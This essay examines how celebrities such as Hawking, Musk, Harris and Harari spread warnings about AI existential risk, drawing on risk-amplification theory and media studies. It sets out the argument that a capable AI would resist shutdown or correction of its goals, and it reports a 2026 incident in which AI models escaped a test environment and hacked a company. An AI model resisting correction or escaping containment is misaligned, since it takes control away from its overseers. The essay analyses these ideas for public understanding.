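# Celebrities and public intellectuals in the spread of AI risk warnings

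## Who the famous warners are and what they warn about

Since 2014, celebrities and public intellectuals who do no research on artificial intelligence (AI) have told many people that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the writers Sam Harris and Yuval Noah Harari have all given some version of this warning, and actors, royals and YouTube stars have since joined them. Other well-known intellectuals have answered that the fear is groundless. People can easily confuse a speaker's credibility with the soundness of the argument, but either can be present without the other.

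An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would probably not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else is not superintelligent. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its makers or users intend.

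Most of the warnings rest on a short argument. Engineers try to give a system a goal, but the goal it ends up with may differ from the one they intended. With a weak system, the mistake does little harm because they can switch it off and try again. But switching a system off or rewriting its goal would stop it from achieving that goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to prevent both, even if it isn't conscious and doesn't hate anyone. If it is also far more capable than its makers and can outplan them, it may succeed, and they might then be unable to correct the mistake.

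Critics dispute several of these steps. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless someone builds one in. Defenders of the argument reply that nobody needs to build it in, since staying switched on is useful for almost any other goal. The two sides also disagree about whether superintelligence is possible or near, and about how far a system's goals are likely to stray.

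### Where the speakers' fame comes from

Stephen Hawking, who was famous for his work in physics, wrote a warning about AI with two other physicists and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. The Independent published it as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), a title that refers to a film then in cinemas. They argued that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone can control it. Russell was the only one of the four who worked on AI, but the newspaper named only Hawking in the headline.

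Musk and Bill Gates made their fortunes in technology, so they were closer to the subject than Hawking, though neither was an AI researcher. Musk was running the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX when he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably the biggest existential threat, as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) reported that he also called for international regulation. Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). He expected the danger a few decades after machines had begun to take over many jobs. Musk now heads a frontier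 AI company, one of the firms that build the most capable models.

Harris and Harari are public intellectuals who explain large ideas to a general audience. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) introduced Harris as a neuroscientist, philosopher and best-selling author. Harris's talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), made roughly the argument set out above and has had about 6.2 million views on TED's site. Harari, a historian who wrote *Sapiens*, made a different argument, which a reader can accept without accepting Harris's. In an essay for The Economist, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation*, he wrote about machines that have learned to manipulate language, setting aside the old fear of machines that kill or enslave people by physical means.

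Entertainers and royals joined later, mostly by signing joint statements. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* named Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and the actor Stephen Fry among those who signed one and added their own comments.

Online creators have the largest followings. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign page from autumn 2026, lists the engineer and video maker Mark Rober with 83.1 million subscribers and the animated science channel Kurzgesagt with 25.6 million. The campaign puts the total above 300 million, counting a viewer once for every channel they follow. All the signatories ask for a global slowdown through international agreements, but their reasons vary. The maker of Joseph's Machines, a channel about elaborate contraptions, cited a July 2026 incident in which AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a real company,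 which is close to the argument about loss of control. Lindsay Nikole and Jenny Hoyos gave reasons further from that argument. Nikole wrote that she signed to protect the environment and was also worried about critical thinking and creativity, while Hoyos was concerned about misinformation.

Not everyone who spreads the warnings believes the strongest form of them. The science presenter Hank Green made a paid post with ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, 2026) that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill us, though he took the various views seriously. ControlAI's own figures show why it works with such people. All the videos on its YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

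Famous intellectuals who publicly dismiss existential risk from AI include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Noam Chomsky. They too are famous for work in other fields, so a listener who discounts Hawking because he was a physicist should also discount them. Some less famous sceptics worked on AI. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, written by an AI expert, said that Hawking was wrong and that people would never be "silicon slaves". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge for a "decently long time", but granted that nobody could know what a machine cleverer than us would do.

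Unlike all of these, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became famous for AI research itself, so nobody can object that they are straying outside their field when they warn of catastrophe. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) awarded Hinton and John Hopfield the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies machine learning with artificial neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and LeCun.

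People in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's stated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. Bengio put his at about 20% in 2023, while LeCun put his below 0.01% in 2024. Hinton gave two figures in 2024: more than 50% based on his own reading of the evidence, and 10 to 20% after allowing for the views of colleagues who disagreed. All three won the same prize for the same line of work, yet Bengio's and Hinton's estimates are at least a thousand times LeCun's, so a listener who wants to defer to the experts still has to choose which ones.

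### The warnings from 2014 to autumn 2026

Over these years the warners asked for more. In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors complained that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the risks. By 2023 signatories wanted a six-month pause, and by 2025 they wanted a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public backed it. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not sign the 2025 statement, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*, but less than a year later Musk and Altman publicly endorsed a slower pace.

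- 1 May 2014: Hawking and colleagues publish their article on whether anyone can control AI.
- 24 October 2014: Musk speaks at MIT of "summoning the demon".
- December 2014: Hawking tells the BBC that full AI could end the human race.
- 28 January 2015: Gates says that he shares Musk's concern.
- June 2016: Harris gives his TED talk.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes a letter calling for a six-month pause; Musk is among the signatories, who eventually number more than 33,000 by the count in Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*.
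- 28 April 2023: The Economist publishes Harari's essay, a date recorded in Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*.
- May 2023: AI researchers, company heads and public figures sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 8 October 2024: Hinton wins the Nobel Prize.
- October 2025: Prince Harry, Meghan, Fry and Harari sign the call to prohibit superintelligence.
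- March 2026: Trade unions, religious bodies and AI safety groups endorse *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).
- May 2026: Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical, one of the events that campaigners cite in Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026).
- July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petition Washington to back an international means of slowing AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
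- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from the AI company Anthropic over what Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported as a failure to take in the "civilizational stakes".
- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for a slower pace of development, and Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agree, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounted.
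- Autumn 2026: Online creators launch the Team Human campaign.
- 23 November 2026: Calls to halt the AI race grow as Zuckerberg says that superintelligence is arriving, by the account in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

Unlike the others, Coxon, who was 27, was hardly known to the public. Yet one of his posts about his resignation had 24.1 million views within two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). A warning can evidently reach a mass audience without a celebrity, at least when it comes from someone who has just quit a job in the industry.

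### Expertise, trustworthiness and the weight of a warning

Psychologists have studied for decades why audiences believe one speaker over another. Carl Hovland, who led much of the early research at Yale University, divided the problem into who says what to whom, according to an open textbook from eCampusOntario. Source credibility, which belongs to the "who", is the audience's judgement of a speaker's expertise and trustworthiness, or roughly whether the speaker knows the truth and would tell it.

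A speaker's expertise and trustworthiness are separate questions. A psychology textbook from Macmillan gives the example of the actor Dennis Haysbert, who recommended an insurance company in television commercials. Viewers had no reason to think he knew how insurers compared, so they could doubt his expertise, and they knew the company was paying him, so they could doubt his trustworthiness. Hawking had no evident financial motive for his warning, but he had no research record in AI. The head of an AI company knows the technology well but has billions of dollars at stake in what the public and governments think of it.

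Audiences do not apply these tests very reliably. Good looks make a speaker more persuasive, though they have no bearing on whether the speaker is right. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from a source they distrusted, but their doubt faded as they stopped connecting the content with its source. According to the summary in Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, after four weeks arguments from the less credible sources had changed as many minds as arguments from the more credible ones. If the same holds for warnings about AI, people may keep a claim long after they have forgotten whether it came from a Nobel laureate or a film star.

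Credibility in this sense describes how far people do move when someone speaks. How far they should move is a matter of probability, and the tool for it is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a statement is if the thing it asserts is true than if it is false. The rule for using it is

odds after the warning = odds before × (probability of the warning if the danger is real ÷ probability of the warning if it is not).

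Suppose a woman who lives beside a frozen lake warns passers-by with probability 0.6 when the ice is too thin to walk on and 0.1 when it is safe. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6, so a walker who hears it should multiply his odds of thin ice by 6. If he started at a 10% chance, his odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. If he started at 0.1%, the same warning raises the probability only to about 0.6%. Two people can therefore give the same speaker the same weight and reasonably end up with very different probabilities.

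Both parts of credibility affect the ratio. Suppose the woman cannot tell thin ice from thick and warns people on three days in ten whatever its state. The ratio is then 0.3 ÷ 0.3, or 1, so her warning should not change the walker's mind, however sincere she is. Now suppose she is a good judge of ice but owns the toll bridge across the lake, and warns with probability 0.5 even when the ice is safe. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the walker who began at 10% moves to about 12%. Her conflict of interest gives her a reason to warn whether or not the ice is thin, but it has no effect on the ice itself. A walker who can drill a hole and measure the thickness has less need to consider her credibility, just as a reader who can follow the argument about AI can weigh it directly.

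The same calculation applies to reassurance. Its weight as evidence depends on how much more likely a sceptic would be to dismiss the danger if it were absent than if it were real. If someone would dismiss the danger in either case, their doing so is no evidence that it is absent.

Several warnings together are harder to weigh. If a second neighbour tests the ice himself and is as reliable as the first, his warning multiplies the odds by 6 again, and the walker's estimate, which began at 10% and rose to 40%, should rise to 80%. If he is only repeating what the first neighbour told him, it should stay at 40%. Famous people often hear of a danger from one another. In the remarks Engadget quoted, Gates said he agreed with Musk, and how much his warning added to Musk's depends on how far he had worked the matter out for himself.

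## How a remark by a famous person becomes a public fear

Most people who know that Hawking and Musk feared AI must have learned it secondhand, from a headline, a broadcast or a friend's post, and what reached them depended on what everyone in between had kept, dropped and added. The best-known account of this process is the social amplification of risk, the theory that media, groups and institutions strengthen or weaken a risk signal as they pass it on. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why some hazards that experts rated as minor caused great public alarm, while well-documented dangers such as smoking and indoor radon attracted little interest. One of their main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident led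 to stricter regulation, more opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors around the world.

### From signal to ripple

The process starts with a signal, which is any piece of information about a danger. Whoever passes it on is an "amplification station", which might be a scientist, a newspaper, a campaign group, a public agency or a friend. Each station takes in only part of the information it receives, interprets that part and sends out a new message to suit its own audience, so the signal can change both when it is received and when it is passed on. The signal tends to grow when there is a lot of information, when people dispute it, when it is told dramatically and when it calls up strong images, as the word "nuclear" calls up a mushroom cloud.

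The people who receive the message simplify it further, compare it with their values and discuss it with friends. Some then act, perhaps by avoiding a product or demanding new rules, and their actions have secondary effects on people who had nothing to do with the original danger. Kasperson and colleagues described what happened when Switzerland ordered 200 tons of a Swiss cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or, burnt because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25%. Effects like these are also news and can start the process again.

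Fame matters mostly at the filtering stage. According to Kasperson and colleagues, a message from "a group of Nobel laureates" may get past filters that stop other messages, and a prestigious source can make up for thin content, at least in the short run. But an unknown person can also send a strong signal if the event seems to reveal something. One of their examples was an official resigning on grounds of conscience, which suggests to outsiders that the managers are hiding a danger. That may partly explain why Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted so much attention.

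AI fits the theory awkwardly. Kasperson and colleagues had in mind "risk events", meaning actual occurrences such as leaks and accidents. Superintelligence did not exist in 2014, so the signal consisted of people talking about accidents it might cause.

It is also unclear what "amplified" should mean here. According to the James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic*, people have asked from the outset what the process is supposed to amplify. Researchers can compare public concern about radon with estimates of how many people it kills. No such figure exists for superintelligence, and the best-known AI researchers give probabilities of catastrophe that differ a thousandfold. The framework is therefore best used to suggest where to look when tracing how a warning spread, but it can't establish that people ended up more afraid than they should have been. *The social amplification of risk framework*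 (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) calls it a framework, not a theory, and acknowledges the complaint that nobody can test it.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Hawking and three colleagues took the film *Transcendence* as the starting point for an article they published in May 2014. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history". The website io9 headlined its report "Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'", which turned AI itself into the mistake. The Daily Dot objected that "could" deserved italics and that the essay also dwelt on benefits. The Huffington Post's headline described Hawking as "terrified" of AI, although that word does not appear in the article. Neither io9's headline nor the Huffington Post's mentioned his three co-authors.

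Some of those who passed the article on had ties to its writers. The University of Cambridge (2014) publicised it within days and mentioned that Hawking, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The article had praised the centre, along with three other nonprofit institutes, for taking the problem seriously. A reader who saw the warning in The Independent and then in a notice from Cambridge might have counted two sources when there was only one.

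The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, made the case for this worry at length. Far more people probably saw Musk's August tweet recommending it, in which he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he spoke at an aerospace symposium at MIT. His remark about "summoning the demon" came one hour and seven minutes into the video, according to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*. He was answering an audience question about whether he planned to enter the field. Musk hedged ("If I were to guess") and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight.

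Musk's line about the demon spread further than his hedge. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* compared the danger he described with two fears already in the news, neither of which he had mentioned in his answer. The article also reported his call for regulation, but anyone who read only the headline would have missed it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quoted him at greater length, including his comments on oversight. Its intended readers already cared about the subject and were presumably a much smaller audience.

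In December 2014, Hawking warned in a BBC interview that full AI could end the human race. He was answering a question about the new system that helped him communicate, which used a basic form of AI to predict his next word. RNZ's *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014) went online in New Zealand at 9:56 the next morning, when it was still the previous evening in Britain.

Commentators soon joined in, and people who read past the headlines could find some careful argument. Dowe (2014), in *Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?*, credited Hawking with having "revived the debate". Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another of the four nonprofits that Hawking and his co-authors had praised. He wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book had the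 media "buzzing". He then corrected the popular picture, explaining that the concern had nothing to do with machines waking up and turning malicious. He also reported a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, who on average gave a 40% chance that AI able to do most human jobs would be "on balance good" for humanity and an 8% chance that it would bring existential catastrophe.

Experiments suggest that this sort of simplification is normal. Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass information about a risk along a chain of ten. According to a 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues, the messages became shorter, less accurate and less like one another as they were passed along. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe the result as a case of social risk amplification. News reporting differs from the experiment because journalists can go back to the original article, which they could have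 found with one click in May 2014.

The Future of Life Institute, whose scientific advisory board included both Hawking and Musk, responded in January 2015 with an open letter. It circulated the letter at its first conference, in Puerto Rico, and made it public on 12 January. The letter had more than 150 original signatories. It was four paragraphs long and mild, describing the possible benefits of AI as huge and asking for research on how to obtain them while avoiding "pitfalls". An accompanying twelve-page document listed research topics, from self-driving cars and autonomous weapons to the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence. Musk then donated a large sum to the institute for research grants.

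In the theory's terms, the letter and the money were secondary effects, and they were close to what Hawking and his colleagues had asked for in May. Kasperson and colleagues had recognized in 1988 that amplification can trigger useful precautions as well as panic. But the publicity does not fully explain the letter and the money, because the institute existed before Musk spoke at MIT and some of the scientists who signed had been thinking about the subject for years.

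### What Twitter data show about the turn in 2014

In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (2020), Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman applied the social amplification framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. They wanted to know when people began to associate AI with risk to any significant extent, what kind of risk they had in mind, and what prompted the association.

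The perceived risk was mostly existential, and this concern became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, when Musk made his "demon" remark and Hawking gave his BBC interview. People had other worries too. Religious conservatives objected to sex robots, as did feminist groups, who thought the robots would reinforce stereotypes. Neri and Cozman concluded that experts taking public positions, not actual disasters, had been the "real movers" of the perceived risk.

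Automated systems had already caused some expensive accidents by then. Neri and Cozman cite the official report on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and an account of the erratic trades that faulty software at the firm Knight sent out in August 2012. If people had learned to fear AI from accidents, one might have expected these to frighten them more, although many people would not have thought of trading software as AI.

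The finding is plausible, but several other explanations fit the same data. Musk and Hawking both made their remarks in the fourth quarter of 2014, soon after Bostrom's book came out, so the timing cannot separate the influence of the two men and the book. Films may also have contributed. According to the publisher's description of *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Neri, 2020), comics, television and cinema converged with the public lectures of well-known figures. AI was also improving quickly during these years, which gave people a reason to talk about its dangers regardless of who else was doing so.

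Neri and Cozman acknowledge that they did not reconstruct the network through which the fear spread, and that doing so would take a further study. Without one, nobody can tell how many users were sharing Hawking's words, how many were sharing a newspaper's version of them, and how many had reached the same worry independently. The posts are also an imperfect measure of public fear, because Twitter's users are not a cross-section of the public and a post that mentions extinction may be a joke.

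Neri and Cozman call Hawking and Musk "experts", so someone who read only the paper's title might suppose that AI researchers had alarmed the public. The publisher of Neri's book describes the two men more accurately as "prominent public figures". Under that description, the finding is that perceived risk changed when famous people spoke. It gives little evidence about what would have happened if an equally qualified but obscure scientist had said the same things.

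### Other measurements of attention

Interest in AI had been rising for years before Hawking and Musk spoke. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched every article The New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million, and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three people to read each paragraph and mark how optimistic it was and which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed. Articles about AI became much more common from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one.

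The share of articles about AI that mentioned a fear of losing control of it was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. But Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in thirty years, and they counted a paragraph if just one of its three readers saw the concern there. When they checked that rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express the concern. They found some support for the trend when they trained a program on the newspaper data and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where mentions of lost control followed a similar pattern.

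In one of their examples, from 2009, the newspaper reported on its front page that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The scientists had met at Asilomar in California, on a panel that Horvitz co-chaired. Researchers could therefore get this worry into the news without help from a physicist or a billionaire. By 2015 another article in the same newspaper was introducing the problem as something that led "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry". Two articles are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the celebrities adopted a fear that was already circulating and became the names associated with it.

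Manikonda and Kambhampati reached opposite answers in two versions of the same paper, *Tweeting AI*, on whether experts' posts spread further than other people's. The first version (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017) defined experts as 30 "AI influencers" from a list by IBM, including Musk. Other users retweeted 35% of these experts' posts at least once, compared with 63% of posts by general users tweeting about AI. The second version (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017) defined experts as 9,851 people whose profiles suggested that they worked or studied in the field. This time the experts' share was slightly higher, at 72% against 69%.

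In the first version, a typical post by an influencer got no retweets, but the average was about 40, twice the average for everyone else. The most popular influencer post got 31,297 retweets, compared with 3,364 for the most popular post by an ordinary user. Fame gave a few remarks enormous reach but did not make every remark spread. The comparison is rough because the influencer data include all their posts, not only those about AI. The second version is harder to trust on this point because it gives a median of zero retweets for both groups, which cannot be right if more than two-thirds of the posts in each group had at least one.

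Both versions describe the experts as more negative about AI than the general users. In the second, however, the experts used more emotional language of every kind, and their ratio of positive to negative language was higher, at about 5.4 to 1 against 3.3 to 1 for the general users. The general users posted most often about how automation would affect the future. This topic made up 37% of their AI posts, and its typical words included "jobs" and "business". These results are compatible with Neri and Cozman's finding, since people on Twitter may have thought mostly of extinction when they connected AI with risk, while most talk about AI had little to do with risk.

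The media covered AI far more in later years than in 2014. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that about 40% of the media mentions of AI that Brantner and Saurwein found between 1991 and 2018 came from 2018 alone. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several more studies that found a sharp rise in recent years. The two famous remarks of 2014 came early in this growth, when there was less other AI news to draw attention away from them.

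A small number of outlets relay many of the warnings. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) drew on 12,385 articles about negative impacts of AI, and 18 American outlets published 48% of them. Forbes published the most, with 836, followed among American outlets by Fortune and Business Insider. The Guardian published 38% of the British articles. Business publications routinely cover company heads, which may give a warning from someone like Musk an advantage over one from a professor, though nobody seems to have tested this. The New York Times published only 3% of the sample, which is a reason to be careful about treating it as representative of the press, let alone the public.

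All these studies count messages. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues observed that researchers had put more effort into measuring coverage than into working out how it changes what people think. *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) comes closer to measuring that effect by combining questionnaires with posts from X (formerly Twitter), but the questionnaires covered topics such as privacy and cybersecurity. To show that a famous remark caused a public fear, someone would have needed to survey the same people about extinction before and after October 2014.

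### The complaint that celebrities crowded out the researchers

By early 2015 some AI researchers were annoyed. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, thought that one-sided coverage of the supposed dangers was casting doubt on the field, and in February Bloomberg ran an article headlined "Is Elon Musk Right About AI? Researchers Don't Think So". Part of the objection was to who was giving the warnings. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos argues that Hawking and Musk influenced discussion of AI policy between 2014 and 2018 despite having little or no knowledge of how to program AI. Galanos also notes that some researchers remembered the "AI winters", periods when funding had dried up, and were wary of anything that sounded like hype.

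This was largely fair as a complaint about attention. Even people sympathetic to the warnings agreed. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015), a post on the Future of Life Institute's own site, described the media as focusing "relentlessly" on Musk, Hawking and Gates. When dozens of AI specialists signed the January letter, The Guardian's headline was about "experts including Elon Musk", and The Independent's began with Hawking and Musk. The BBC named no celebrity but reported that experts had pledged "to rein in AI research", although the letter had asked for more research of a particular kind.

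But most AI researchers would have had little press attention anyway. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* summarises research which found that the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space over thirty years of American and British coverage. The reporting was also concentrated, with one journalist, Cade Metz, writing more than 200 of the 3,098 articles sampled from four outlets over 11 years. Celebrities may have displaced a handful of prominent professors, but not the thousands of researchers whom reporters never called.

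The complaint was weaker where it implied that the whole field thought the fear was nonsense. Signatories of the January letter included the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the founders of DeepMind and well-known researchers at Google, Microsoft and Stanford, according to the World Economic Forum's *What risks does artificial intelligence pose?* (2015), whose author also signed the letter. Another signatory, the AI researcher Francesca Rossi, said it was important for everybody to know that people in the field took these concerns seriously.

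Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who considered superintelligence a serious existential risk and people who, like Etzioni, resented the coverage. The signatures show that many leading researchers thought safety worth studying, which is a much weaker claim than a prediction of doom or what Musk said at MIT.

The writer Scott Alexander collected better evidence of what individual researchers believed. According to Krakovna, he included only researchers who had made several strong statements about the risk or about a near-term leap in AI, and who were either full professors with many highly cited papers or respected scientists in industry. Some of them clearly shared the worry. He did not claim that the sample was representative, and his method could not have shown how common the view was. He was struck by how little the two camps disagreed about what to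 do. Sceptics said that human-level AI was far off and that banning research would be idiotic, but that a few bright people should probably start on the problem. The worried researchers said much the same but put more emphasis on starting the work.

Newspapers had little interest in that degree of agreement, and researchers who tried to calm people also risked adding to their concern. Kasperson and colleagues had warned in 1988 that public disputes between experts tend to make people more uncertain, and more concerned if they already fear the danger. They also repeated the physicist Alvin Weinberg's observation that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. A researcher who told a reporter that Musk was wrong also helped keep his remark in the news.

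## How Hawking and Sam Harris retold the argument

Hawking and Harris simplified the argument a good deal before journalists simplified it further. They had to fit the case that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes over hundreds of pages into a newspaper column, a few answers on Reddit or a short talk. Both gave a fair account of why machines might one day outthink us. They were less reliable on why such machines would do anything we didn't want, the part of the argument that sceptics such as LeCun attack.

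### Hawking's three versions

The article that Hawking and his three colleagues wrote for The Independent in 2014 is mostly about what machines could do. They argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged in ways that compute better than a human brain. They borrowed the mathematician Irving Good's 1965 idea that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design. Such machines might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. But they don't explain why a machine would turn these abilities against its makers instead of doing as it was told.

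In October 2015, Hawking answered questions about AI from Reddit users in an exchange reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). A teacher of AI complained that students kept raising the Terminator and that the media presented Hawking as a believer in "evil AI". Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He argued that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, so people would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with theirs. He asked the teacher to imagine running a hydroelectric project that would flood an anthill. The teacher would have nothing against the ants, but they would drown anyway.

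The anthill comparison is a good corrective to the image of AI as the Terminator, since it shows that a machine could do great harm without hating anyone. But people will design the AI, or at least decide how to train it, whereas ants have no part in designing engineers. The obvious question is why people couldn't give the AI goals that include keeping them alive. The comparison doesn't address this because it assumes that the goals already conflict.

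Another questioner, a biologist, wrote that organisms compete for resources because evolution selected them for reproducing, and that there was no reason to expect the same of a machine. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could in principle have any goals at all. He then cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's point that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources as a means to whatever goal it had. The argument depends heavily on this step, and Hawking explained it correctly in a couple of sentences. He also wrote that researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, and that nobody should trust a person who claimed to know for sure.

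The press preferred Hawking's ant analogy. The Independent's *Artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever* said that computers might become so competent that they "kill us by accident". That isn't quite what Hawking described, since the engineer in his analogy may know the ants are there.

His last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out in October 2018, seven months after he died. The chapter on AI reuses much of the 2014 article and the Reddit answers, often word for word, and the anthill is there again. Omohundro's point is missing. The chapter suggests instead that AI could "develop a will of its own", in conflict with ours, a line that The Washington Times (2018) quoted while warning that artificially intelligent beings "will soon rule". ("Soon" was the newspaper's word. Hawking thought computers were likely to overtake people at some point in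 the next hundred years, if they kept doubling in speed and memory every eighteen months.)

The new line brings back some of the misunderstanding that Hawking had corrected on Reddit. It implies that the danger begins when a machine drops the goal people gave it and adopts another. In Omohundro's version, the machine resists interference to achieve the goal it already has.

The chapter ends with the question of whether people could simply pull the plug. Hawking answered with a joke in which people ask a computer whether there is a God, and it replies "There is now" and fuses the plug. The joke, which resembles a 1954 short story by Fredric Brown, is easy to remember, but it leaves out the reason a computer would protect its plug, which Hawking had given in his earlier Reddit answers. The book appeared after his death, so the omission may not have been his choice.

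### Harris's three assumptions

Harris presented part of his 2016 talk as a challenge. Anyone who doubted that superintelligent AI was possible, or that it was coming, had to find something wrong with one of three assumptions. Together they make the following argument:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will keep improving their intelligent machines.
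3. Human beings are not at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.
4. So people will eventually build machines far more intelligent than themselves.

Harris also drew a more alarming conclusion, that it was very difficult to see how progress in AI "won't destroy us or inspire us to destroy ourselves". The first half of that conclusion, in which the machines destroy us, needs at least two more premises:

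5. The machines' goals will differ from ours in ways that matter.
6. People will not be able to correct or stop the machines when that happens.

Harris supported the claim about information processing by arguing that brains are made of atoms and are generally intelligent, so matter can produce general intelligence. Even a philosopher who thinks that no computer could ever be conscious can accept this, because Harris was talking about what machines can do "whether they're conscious or not". But the existence of brains doesn't show that people will work out how to build something equivalent, or that their current methods will get them there. Harris has discussed this kind of doubt with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom he interviewed around the start of 2026 about why large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, won't lead to human-level general intelligence, according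 to an episode list that accompanies The Essential Sam Harris' *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*. That objection leaves open whether a different method would work.

The claim that people will keep improving their machines is weaker than Harris made it sound. He said that the rate of progress doesn't matter because any progress will eventually be enough. Taken literally, this is false. Suppose machines gain 10 points on some scale of intelligence this year, 5 next year, 2.5 the year after that, and so on. They get better every year but never gain more than 20 points in total, so if human intelligence is 30 points away, they never reach it. Harris therefore has to assume that the gains won't shrink in this way. Later progress has been consistent with that assumption. By April 2026 he was discussing a model from Anthropic that had found software flaws programmers had missed for decades.

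Harris also overlooked the possibility that people would choose to stop. When he asked his audience to imagine what could end progress in computing, his examples were nuclear war, a pandemic, an asteroid and Justin Bieber becoming president. He said there was "no brake to pull", but everyone who has since signed a call to prohibit superintelligence is acting on the hope that its development can be stopped.

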